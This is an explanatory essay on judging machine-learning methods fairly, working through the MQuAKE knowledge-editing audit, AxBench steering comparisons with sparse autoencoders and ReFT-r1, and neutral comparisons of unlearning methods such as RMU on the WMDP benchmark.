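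MeLLo keeps the edited facts in a separate store and doesn't change the model's weights. The model splits a question into simpler ones and answers the first. MeLLo then fetches the stored fact closest in meaning and, if it contradicts the model's answer, uses the stored fact instead. The model then moves on to the next simple question. The test closely fits the method, since every item is a chain of separate facts and MeLLo works through them one at a time. This makes MeLLo's win less surprising, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that older methods fail.

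The benchmark's facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover only 37 kinds of relation. The authors kept only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall, although another model may not know the same facts. GPT-3.5 wrote three wordings of each question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. A model with a 50% chance of answering each wording correctly would get credit for 87.5% of the items if its results on the three wordings were independent, but only 50% if it always got all three right or all three wrong.

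The most damaging fault affected tests of many edits at once. Researchers run these tests by pooling the edited facts from hundreds or thousands of items, and one item's edit can change the right answer to another. For example, one item changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, which Tolkien invented. Another item's question is who created the official language of the city where the company Housemarque is based, which is also Helsinki. The answer key lists Shakespeare, because that item's own edit makes him the creator of Finnish. With both edits in the pool, the right answer is Tolkien, so a method that follows the edits correctly is marked wrong.

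#### DeepEdit

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, found that such conflicts invalidated the answers to 998 of the 3,000 items that most researchers used. They released MQuAKE-2002, which leaves out those items, and MQuAKE-Hard, which consists of 429 other items with four edits each. The paper also introduced DeepEdit, a method that builds an answer step by step, checks each possible step against four rules, and tries edited facts before the model's own knowledge.

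The table shows accuracy with GPT-3.5 when the pool contains the edits from all items.

| Version | Steps per question | Edited steps | MeLLo | DeepEdit | DeepEdit's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 20.0% | 38.0% | 18.0 |
| MQuAKE-2002 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 25.1% | 53.7% | 28.6 |
| MQuAKE-Hard | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.6% | 48.0% | 46.4 |

A larger lead on MQuAKE-2002 is partly to be expected from a proper repair, because the better method lost more marks on the broken items. But the repair also changed the mix of questions. An item breaks when another item edits a step that the first leaves unedited, so items with many unedited steps were the most likely to be removed. As the table shows, the remaining questions are shorter and have more edited steps, which favors a method that tries edited facts first.

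The results with a smaller pool suggest that this mattered. When the pool contains the edits from only 100 items, few conflicts arise. Later auditors drew one such sample and found that conflicts affected 14 of the 100 items. Yet DeepEdit's lead over MeLLo with GPT-3.5 rose from 17.3 points on the original items to 28.9 on MQuAKE-2002. Working backwards from the published percentages gives scores of about 21% for DeepEdit and 27% for MeLLo on the third of the benchmark that Wang and colleagues removed, which would put MeLLo ahead there. This estimate is rough, because removing items also changes the pool.

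In MQuAKE-Hard, every question has four steps and four edits, so the model never has to combine an edited fact with one it already knew. DeepEdit scores higher there than on the original items, which is odd for a harder test. Wang and colleagues had a reasonable motive for building MQuAKE-Hard, since more than 60% of the original items have at most two edits. They also tested questions that no edit was supposed to affect, where DeepEdit scored 55.5% and the unedited model 55.7%. This is evidence that DeepEdit does not force edited facts into every answer. Still, long questions that mix edited and unedited steps would have made a fairer hard test.

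Wang and colleagues also scored only the first of the three wordings of each question, instead of giving credit for a correct answer to any of them. Their figures for MeLLo are therefore not comparable with those in the original paper.

#### The audit

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, audited the whole benchmark. They found these faults in the usual 3,000 items:

| Fault | Items affected |
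|---|---|
| Another item's edit changes the answer to an edited item, with all 3,000 edited | 998 (33%) |
| An edit changes the answer to an item meant to stay unedited, with 100 edited | 2,013 (67%) |
| All three wordings leave out part of the question | 672 (22%) |
| Duplicates | 4 |
| Edits that directly contradict each other | 3 |

Zhong and colleagues give a still higher figure in their abstract, 76%, for faults of the second kind in MQuAKE-T, a companion set based on real changes in the world. Neither the 67% nor the 76% affects the published scores of MeLLo and most later methods, because researchers had tested only the edited items. The 33% and the 22% matter more for the results that others had already published. Zhong and colleagues still have a good reason to test unedited items too, since a method that handles edits well may spoil answers that should stay the same.

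The audit provides less evidence about rankings than its error rates might suggest. Zhong and colleagues give scores before and after the repair for only two methods, MeLLo and their own GWalk, and the order stays the same. With the model Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited items, MeLLo's score rose from 14.4% to 14.6% and GWalk's rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, so the errors had hidden much of GWalk's lead. On MQuAKE-T, however, the repair reduced that lead from 15.6 points to 10.5.

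They also ran several published methods on the repaired items. In this table all 3,000 items are edited, which most closely matches the all-edited setting in the DeepEdit paper.

| Model | MeLLo | DeepEdit | GWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.8% | under 1% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | under 1% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.3% | 12.6% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 5.4% | 66.7% |

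DeepEdit beat MeLLo on all three models in its own paper, but here it wins on two models and loses on three. The repair probably didn't cause this, because the models are different too. Zhong and colleagues think the scores below 1% arose because the models could not follow the format of the examples in the prompt. If so, those scores reflect under-tuned baselines, with prompts that didn't suit the models, and are weak evidence about the idea behind the method. Two of the auditors had also worked on DeepEdit, so hostility to it is an unlikely explanation.

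The audit introduces both a repaired benchmark and a new method, GWalk. GWalk wins on every model by at least 35 points, but this result calls for the same caution as any other method's win on a benchmark from the same paper. GWalk stores each edited fact as a subject, a relation and an object, the same format Zhong and colleagues used to build every item in MQuAKE. It begins by having the model list the relations in a question, and Zhong and colleagues had another model rewrite the questions so that none of the relations was missing. The audit presents GWalk as free of tricks specific to MQuAKE, though it acknowledges that the benchmark covers only facts that fit this format.

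They also tried GWalk on RippleEdit, a benchmark by other researchers. With one edit at a time, it beat the best rival in all six tests, but by only 0.6 to 6.1 points. When they adapted RippleEdit to hold many edits at once, GWalk beat MeLLo, the only rival they ran, by 10 to 44 points. GWalk's advantage therefore seems real but heavily dependent on having many edits to search through.

The audit also gives an example of training and test data from the same source. PokeMQA trained parts of its method on 6,218 MQuAKE items outside the usual 3,000, then tested the method on those 3,000. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether this gave PokeMQA an unfair advantage, but their results suggest that it did. They ran PokeMQA with Vicuna-7B on a conflict-free version of MQuAKE that has separate training and test portions. PokeMQA scored 30.8% on edited items from the training portion and 3.3% on edited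 items from the test portion. The test portion is harder in general, but GWalk's score fell only from 62.1% to 44.6%.

MQuAKE's developers confirmed the faults and released a corrected set of 3,000 items. According to Zhong and colleagues, this set removes the conflicts between edited items, but 633 items still have incomplete questions and 17 are duplicates. Researchers still use MQuAKE in various forms. *K-Edit* (2025) uses a set of 3,000 questions, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses a selection of 599 two-step questions. Others have written new tests alongside new methods, as in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024), which adds a dataset of 2,947 questions. Two papers that both report accuracy "on MQuAKE" may therefore have used different items, answer keys and rules for giving credit, and a reader should check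 all three before comparing their numbers.

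## Strengthening the baselines on the same benchmark: model steering

A benchmark with a correct answer key can still give a misleading ranking if its authors ran the rival methods badly, as may have happened to DeepEdit in the MQuAKE audit. Fixing this requires tuning the losing methods properly and rerunning them on the same benchmark. Several teams have done at least part of this with AxBench, a model steering benchmark released in January 2025 together with a new steering method.

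### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Steering means changing these activations while the model writes, to bring out a concept. To make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, researchers look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to the bridge and add a multiple of it at one layer. If the multiple is too small, it has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. Safety researchers hope to use steering to control a model's behaviour without retraining it.

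One source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns the features from unlabelled text, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one represents. Neuronpedia, a public website, offers labels that language models wrote from the text that activates each feature.

### How AxBench scores steering

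*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used these labels as its concepts, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, which are small open models from Google. For each concept, the steered model responded to ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. The benchmark used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to calculate the final score.

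The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which also runs from 0 to 2:

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but if any rating is 0, the score is 0. A response that just repeats "bridge" therefore scores 0, and so does a fluent, relevant response that never mentions the bridge, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

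GPT-4o-mini also wrote the examples that most of the competing methods learned from, so as the judge it may give higher scores to text in its own style. The autoencoders could not benefit from this bias because they learned their features without those examples. But another method that used the same examples still scored poorly, so a shared style can't be enough to do well.

### ReFT-r1, the method introduced with the benchmark

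ReFT-r1 is short for rank-1 representation finetuning. It learns one direction, w, for each concept from 144 examples, half of which express the concept. Training works as follows:

1. For each token, take the dot product of its activations h with w, and replace any negative result with zero. This gives a detection score, ReLU(h · w), for how strongly the concept is present.
2. Average the k highest detection scores in the passage.
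3. Multiply w by that average and add the result to the activations of every token.
4. Adjust w so that the model, with its activations changed in this way, becomes more likely to produce the example response. A penalty on detection scores outside the top k discourages w from responding to everything.

The researchers can then use the same direction to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it. To steer, they add w at a chosen strength, as they do with the directions from other methods.

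### The first results

The table gives the average steering scores that Wu and colleagues reported. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra parameters. DiffMean takes the average activations on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and uses the difference as the steering direction.

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
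|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |

In Wu and colleagues' results, ReFT-r1 scored well below prompting, although they write in one passage that prompting beats all steering methods on average "except for ReFT-r1". ReFT-r1 came close to prompting only on the smaller model, mainly at layer 10. On the larger model, its average score was less than half that of prompting.

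Few joint papers report in the abstract that a simple baseline beat the new method. The result is also hard to attribute to tuning, because prompting got only one prompt per concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, while each steering method had a choice of 14 strengths. More work on the prompts could only have widened prompting's lead.

ReFT-r1's lead over the autoencoders is more doubtful, because it depends on how well Wu and colleagues used the autoencoders. Besides adding a feature's direction to the activations, they did try fixing the feature at a set value, which lowered the average to 0.088, and choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, which gave 0.157. They acknowledged that poor labels at least partly caused the low scores.

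### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the labels describe the wrong thing, because a feature may respond to a word in the input yet do little to make the model write that word. For example, when they strongly amplified a feature that activates on "primary", the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

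They therefore give each feature an output score. They find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature. The score measures how much this raises the probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens, with a small adjustment for its rank. Computing it requires one pass through the model and no labelled data.

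"SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features" drops features with low output scores and averages the AxBench results for the rest. The table shows its scores on Gemma-2-9B beside those originally reported in AxBench.

| Method and source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
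| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement. At layer 31, the filtered autoencoder leads the representation-based methods, which work on activations. At layer 20, they say, it reaches 90.7% of the best method's performance. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, and the autoencoder reaches 86.7% of that score.

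Much of the improvement came from rerunning the unfiltered autoencoder. The rerun accounts for 0.247 of the total 0.330 rise in score at layer 31, and 0.102 of the 0.355 rise at layer 20. Filtering then multiplied the score by about 1.2 at layer 31 and 1.9 at layer 20.

The rerun probably scored higher because the two teams' evaluations differed. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew their own instructions because the original sample was not public. They also averaged each rating over the five test responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages.

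Averaging the ratings before taking the harmonic mean can raise the score a lot. Suppose one response focuses on the bridge but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but omits the bridge, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response first, so both score 0 and their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers a score, so it favours the rerun autoencoder over the rivals, whose scores Arad and colleagues copied from the original paper.

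A later comparison suggests that the filter's effect is real but smaller than threefold. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and scored them as AxBench does. Filtering by output score raised the average from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.255 on Gemma-2-9B, gains of 71% to 80%. The team was proposing a rival method, so it had no reason to exaggerate the filter's effect.

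Wang and colleagues' own filter keeps the features that most change how confident the model is about its next token. Its average scores on the same models were 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the improvements calculated from these averages are 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, so this selection may account for part of the lead.

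### Does filtering change the task?

AxBench pairs each concept with one autoencoder feature, so a filter that drops a feature also drops its concept. Filtering therefore changes which concepts count towards the average, but doesn't improve steering for any single concept.

Arad and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.01 removes about 60% of features in a sample from all layers, so a threshold of 0.1 must remove more. ReFT-r1's score of 0.630, however, is an average over all 500 concepts. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 only on the concepts that remain after filtering, where it might also do better. Until somebody does that, only the unfiltered autoencoder scores are comparable with ReFT-r1's.

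The output score is still useful for predicting which features will steer, since a random filter that kept the same number of features brought no significant improvement in an earlier test. If an autoencoder had several candidate features for one concept, a user could pick the one with the highest output score. That would improve the method without changing the task, and AxBench could measure the improvement over all 500 concepts.

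The choice of layer may also have hurt the autoencoders' performance. Arad and colleagues found that output scores are close to zero for most features in the first half of a model and high mainly in the last third. Two of the four AxBench layers are in the first half. But in the original results, the autoencoders and ReFT-r1 both scored slightly higher at the earlier layer of each model, so the evidence is mixed. Testing every method at the same layers can favour methods that work well at those layers.

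### Does supervision make the autoencoder a different method?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present their work as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each feature, they checked how well its activity in a post predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

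They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the scores came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues reported. Prompting still scored higher, despite the claim in a subtitle that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". They tuned the method fairly carefully, setting aside layer 17 and four of the forums during development. The method did not transfer to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well.

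Some of the gain came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. But simpler labels alone would not explain why the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed. The output score added only a little, so most of the improvement seems to come from matching features to better labels.

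They also ran 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with the original ones. This makes it more likely that the earlier re-test's high unfiltered scores came from its different scoring. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the original scores may also have been low because Wu and colleagues used the same steering strength for every feature, but the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept.

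Supervision removes one advantage of autoencoders, that they need no labelled data. But the features are the same, and people's tags only determine what to call them and which ones to use. I would still call the supervised version the same method if the claim is that autoencoders contain directions that steer well. For someone choosing a tool, it belongs with ReFT-r1 and the other methods that need labels, and should be compared with them on the same labelled posts.

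The larger difference is in how the concepts are chosen. AxBench fixes each concept in advance and tests whether a method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with many features and many tags and keep the pairs that match best, so a tag with no good feature is never tested. Wu and colleagues had also used labelled examples to choose a feature for each fixed concept, but that did not help. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some features score nearly as high on steering as the reported LoRA result, but not how many of the original 500 concepts an autoencoder could handle.

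Jørgensen and Hansen also raise doubts about the judge. For instance, when they steered the model towards Spain, it wrote a Spanish comment in some code, but the judge rated the concept as absent. In a small trial, Danish students gave some more generous ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, but showed no clear signs of favouring one steering method.

### How ReFT-r1 has fared

Neither of these attempts to rehabilitate autoencoders reran ReFT-r1, so they provide little evidence about whether that method's score was too high. Later work on AxBench mostly uses ReFT-r1 as a baseline. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces a training objective called RePS and tests it on the same four sets of concepts. RePS consistently beat the standard language-modelling objective, and the paper classes ReFT-r1 among methods trained with that objective. *HyperSteer* (2025) uses one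 network to produce steering directions for many concepts, and its baselines also include ReFT-r1, trained separately for each concept.

*MetaSteer* (2026) treats prompting as the strongest baseline on AxBench and lists HyperSteer's reported score below it. It claims that its own method scores higher overall than the reported baselines. So far this is another initial report of a win, but if it holds up, steering has overtaken prompting on this benchmark.

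A search found no score for ReFT-r1 on a steering benchmark built by another group. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) presents such a benchmark and lists ReFT-r1 in its catalogue of methods, but the listing doesn't show that ReFT-r1 was tested. ReFT-r1's original lead over unfiltered autoencoders is large, and nobody has overturned it under the original scoring. It is unknown whether the lead holds with other concepts, instructions and judges.

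### A procedure for equal tuning

In both re-tests that defend autoencoders, the team worked hard on the autoencoders but copied LoRA's score from the original paper. This reverses the bias of the original comparison. A better re-test would put equal effort into every method.

The first step is to list each method's free choices, including those that its authors treated as fixed. For AxBench the list might look like this:

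| Method | Free choices | What Wu and colleagues tried |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wording, number of examples | One generated prompt per concept |
| LoRA | Learning rate, batch size, length of training, layers | A grid of settings, tuned on 10 concepts |
| ReFT-r1 | Learning rate, batch size, length of training, two sparsity settings, layer, strength | A grid of settings, tuned on 10 concepts, and 14 strengths |
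| DiffMean | Layer, strength | 14 strengths |
| Autoencoder | Which autoencoder, which feature, how to apply it, layer, strength | Two ways of choosing a feature, several ways of applying it, and 14 strengths |

On the smaller model, the published grid of tuning settings has 192 combinations for ReFT-r1 and 40 for LoRA, not counting LoRA's choice of layers. But Wu and colleagues chose ReFT-r1's settings by how well it detected concepts, so they may have missed its best settings for steering despite the larger grid. The 10 concepts used for tuning were also among the 500 test concepts, but they were only 2% of the total and can hardly have changed the averages.

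The next step is to give every method the same tuning budget. A simple rule is to try the same number of settings for each method on the same development concepts and choose by the same steering score. A full AxBench run for one method at one layer takes 70,000 responses (500 concepts × 10 instructions × 14 strengths), each with three ratings. Trying 20 settings on 50 separate concepts, with five instructions and 14 strengths, takes another 70,000 (50 × 5 × 14 × 20). Tuning would therefore about double the number of responses to generate and judge, and any training would require additional compute.

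Giving each method the same number of settings is only roughly fair. Prompting has no strength to vary, so testing 20 prompts takes just 5,000 responses, and it would be reasonable to allow more prompts. Experience with a method matters too, so the people running the test could ask each method's developers to suggest the range of settings, then do the tuning themselves.

Finally, the report should give each baseline's published score, its score from an unchanged rerun, and its score after tuning. Only the difference between the last two measures the effect of tuning. The autoencoder at layer 31 had a published score of 0.140, and it scored 0.387 in an unchanged rerun and 0.470 with better-chosen features, so most of the increase did not come from the choice of features.

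*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) comes close to this procedure when it compares LoRA with another method, the shift adapter, on Gemma-2-2B and AxBench's 500 concepts. The researchers tried four learning rates for LoRA and six for the shift adapter. For each concept, they used the rate that gave the best steering score on the other 499. LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867, a difference of 0.047 (interval 0.021 to 0.072). The shift adapter had more rates to choose from, so the unequal number of rates can't explain LoRA's higher score.

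Wu and colleagues had reported only 0.637 and 0.641 for LoRA on the same model. If better tuning explains much of that difference, the LoRA score that the autoencoders nearly matched was a weak baseline. But the later test also used shorter responses and different instructions, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from tuning without rerunning LoRA at its original settings.

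## Finding comparisons made by others: unlearning hazardous knowledge

Tuning and rerunning every baseline is a lot of work, and somebody may already have done it. The results are often in papers about something else, such as a newer method that was compared with older ones.

### How to search and sort

1. Collect the papers that cite the joint paper, using a citation index such as Google Scholar. Search for the method by name too, including any earlier name.
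2. Keep only the papers whose authors ran the method themselves. Many papers cite a joint paper only for its benchmark.
3. For each pair of methods in a paper, check whether any of its authors proposed either one. If none did, the comparison is neutral. Buchka and colleagues used the same rule on the genetic data.
4. For each neutral comparison, write down the underlying model, the data, the scoring rule, the tuning each method received, and the winner on a measure chosen in advance.

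The rule applies to pairs of methods, so a paper that introduces a third method can still compare two older ones neutrally. Author lists need checking for overlap, especially when the joint paper has dozens of authors.

Copied scores can make a result look better supported than it is. A team may run only its own method and take the older scores from the original paper, as both re-tests of autoencoders did with LoRA's score. If ten papers copy a score, it has still been measured only once. A score that matches the original to the last decimal is probably a copy.

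A method can lose a comparison run on a different model for reasons that have little to do with its merits. This is a particular problem in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses some of its knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another. In its example, finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and changing the model or dataset required six more. A poor result in a neutral paper that reuses the original settings on a new model is therefore weak evidence against a method.

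### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25% on average. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. They cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers.

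Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, though one with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together. An unlearning method should therefore lower the score towards 25% without changing the model's other abilities.

Comparing WMDP results requires checking which version they come from. The first release had 4,157 questions and a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). The revised paper has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry) and a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). But some results in the revised paper still come from the first release, including a plot that compares the methods across many settings.

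The team deserves credit for changing its method. CUT pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make the model behave like a novice. Its original result held up, but further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that CUT worked because it made the activations larger. Li and colleagues replaced the novice direction with a random one and got the same performance.

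### How RMU works

RMU trains the model on hazardous text by pushing the activations at one layer towards a large random vector, which later layers have trouble processing. It also trains the model on harmless text, where it keeps the activations close to their original values.

Let h_new(t) be the activations of the model in training at the chosen layer for token t, and h_old(t) those of the original model. Let u be a random vector of length 1, which stays the same throughout training, and let c be a number that sets how large the target is. The two parts of the loss are:

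L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over harmless tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

Training changes the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to make this total as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

α is the weight given to the harmless text. Li and colleagues set it to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Because the distances are squared, moving the activations on harmless text by one unit then adds as much to the loss as being about 35 units (√1,200) from the target on hazardous text.

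The best settings for RMU varied greatly between models. The team used c = 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the larger Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, and α ranged from 350 to 1,600. A later team that used Zephyr's settings on a new model could easily get a poor result.

The harmless text came from Wikipedia. For biology, the hazardous text consisted of research papers, including those the experts had used to write the questions. RMU did not train on the questions, but its training data and the test shared a source. This overlap matters more for the claim that RMU removes a whole field of knowledge than for the ranking, since at least two rival methods trained on the same text. Li and colleagues partly address the problem by reporting that the effect also appeared on a private set of more sensitive questions.

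### The original scores

The team ran three baselines on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains a language model to make the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve its behaviour on other text. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the unwanted data and match them elsewhere. SSD finds the weights that matter most for the unwanted data and shrinks them. In the table, MMLU is a broad exam benchmark, and MT-Bench tests conversation with GPT-4 as the judge.

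| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unchanged | 58.1% | 7.33 | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 57.1% | 7.10 | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB | 51.2% | 1.43 | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Zephyr-7B with SSD | 40.7% | 5.48 | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Zephyr-7B with LLMU | 44.7% | 1.00 | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| Yi-34B, unchanged | 72.6% | 7.65 | 75.3% | 49.7% |
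| Yi-34B with RMU | 70.6% | 7.59 | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, unchanged | 68.2% | 8.30 | 74.8% | 52.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B with RMU | 67.1% | 8.17 | 34.0% | 30.8% |

On Zephyr, RMU does best on every measure. It leads SCRUB by 12.6 points in biology, where each score is based on 1,273 questions and has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A lead that large is very unlikely to come from choosing settings that scored well by chance.

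The competing methods' poor results are not obviously due to careless tuning either, since Li and colleagues searched 36 combinations of settings for LLMU, 36 for SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB. But SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and earlier work had shown that SCRUB does badly when most of the relevant training data is missing, as it was here. LLMU was the only competing method designed for language models, and it lowered the model's score by 13.4 points on MMLU but only 4.2 on hazardous biology. Because it damaged general knowledge more than the knowledge it was meant to remove, it looks more like a failed adaptation than a fair comparison.

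The table has no baselines for the two larger models because Li and colleagues left out methods that had done poorly on Zephyr. This saved computing time, but the best settings for RMU varied a lot between models, so a poor result on Zephyr is weak evidence of how another method would do on Yi with new settings. The claim that RMU beats other methods is therefore supported only by results on one model with seven billion parameters.

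Unlearning also caused some damage that the overall MMLU score doesn't show. On Zephyr, accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, roughly what guessing would give, and accuracy on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Li and colleagues report these drops and call for more precise methods. College biology fell by only about five points, so the damage was concentrated in the subjects closest to the hazardous material.

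### RMU against LLMU, run by others

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) compared RMU and LLMU, two methods proposed by other researchers. Using Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, they tested both methods on WMDP and on a new task of forgetting biology in general, for which they collected Wikipedia articles.

They tuned the methods with about ten runs for each combination of model, method and dataset, looking for a version that scored below 20% on the unwanted knowledge, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. For RMU on Zephyr and WMDP, they instead used the model that RMU's developers had released. The Llama results are the better test because the same people tuned both methods there.

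RMU outperformed LLMU on WMDP. With Llama, LLMU reduced MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 51.2% and the MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17, and RMU offered a better trade-off on both the biology and the cybersecurity questions. RMU also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, far less than LLMU did. On Zephyr, perplexity rose from 7.90 to 8.49 after RMU and to about 30,000 after LLMU.

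On the Wikipedia task, the two methods preserved exam and conversation scores about equally well. In one case LLMU was ahead: Llama kept 60.7% on non-biology exam questions with LLMU, against 54.6% with RMU. RMU still did much better on perplexity. On exam scores, RMU's advantage was clear on the benchmark it was built with but mostly disappeared on new data. Two models are too few to attribute this to a fit between the method and its benchmark, but such a fit is to be expected when one paper introduces both.

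The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to LLMU. Doshi and Stickland left out one of LLMU's three training terms because their data were not in question-and-answer form, and they acknowledge that including it might have helped. They also saved 20 versions from each RMU run but 10 from each LLMU run. Both methods' results varied a lot between versions, so RMU had more chances to produce a good one.

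Even so, LLMU did much better here than in the original paper. The selection rule required an MT-Bench score above 5, while the original paper's LLMU model scored 1.00. That baseline was probably weak, as LoRA's may have been on AxBench, but a stronger version of LLMU still generally lost.

The two papers also show why combining scores copied from different papers can mislead. The same released Zephyr model, trained with RMU, scored 31.2% on hazardous biology in the original paper and 14.6% in the later one. Li and colleagues counted whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most likely, so it always gave an answer. Doshi and Stickland used a slightly different prompt and let the model fail to answer, which they counted as wrong. A table that took LLMU's score from one paper and RMU's from the other would mostly show the difference between the papers' scoring rules.

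### RMU against NPO, in a paper on a third method

*OFMU* (Asif and Amiri, 2025) introduced a method of the same name and compared it with several older ones, including RMU and NPO. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains a model to avoid unwanted answers. Since Asif and Amiri proposed neither RMU nor NPO, their results provide a neutral comparison of the two.

The main language comparison uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, and the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Forget quality is 1 for a model retrained without the unwanted data, and utility measures what the model can still do. The table shows averages over five runs.

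| Model | Share to forget | Forget quality: NPO | RMU | OFMU | Utility: NPO | RMU | OFMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5% | 0.09 | about 0 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 0.42 | about 0 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 0.14 | about 0 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
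| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

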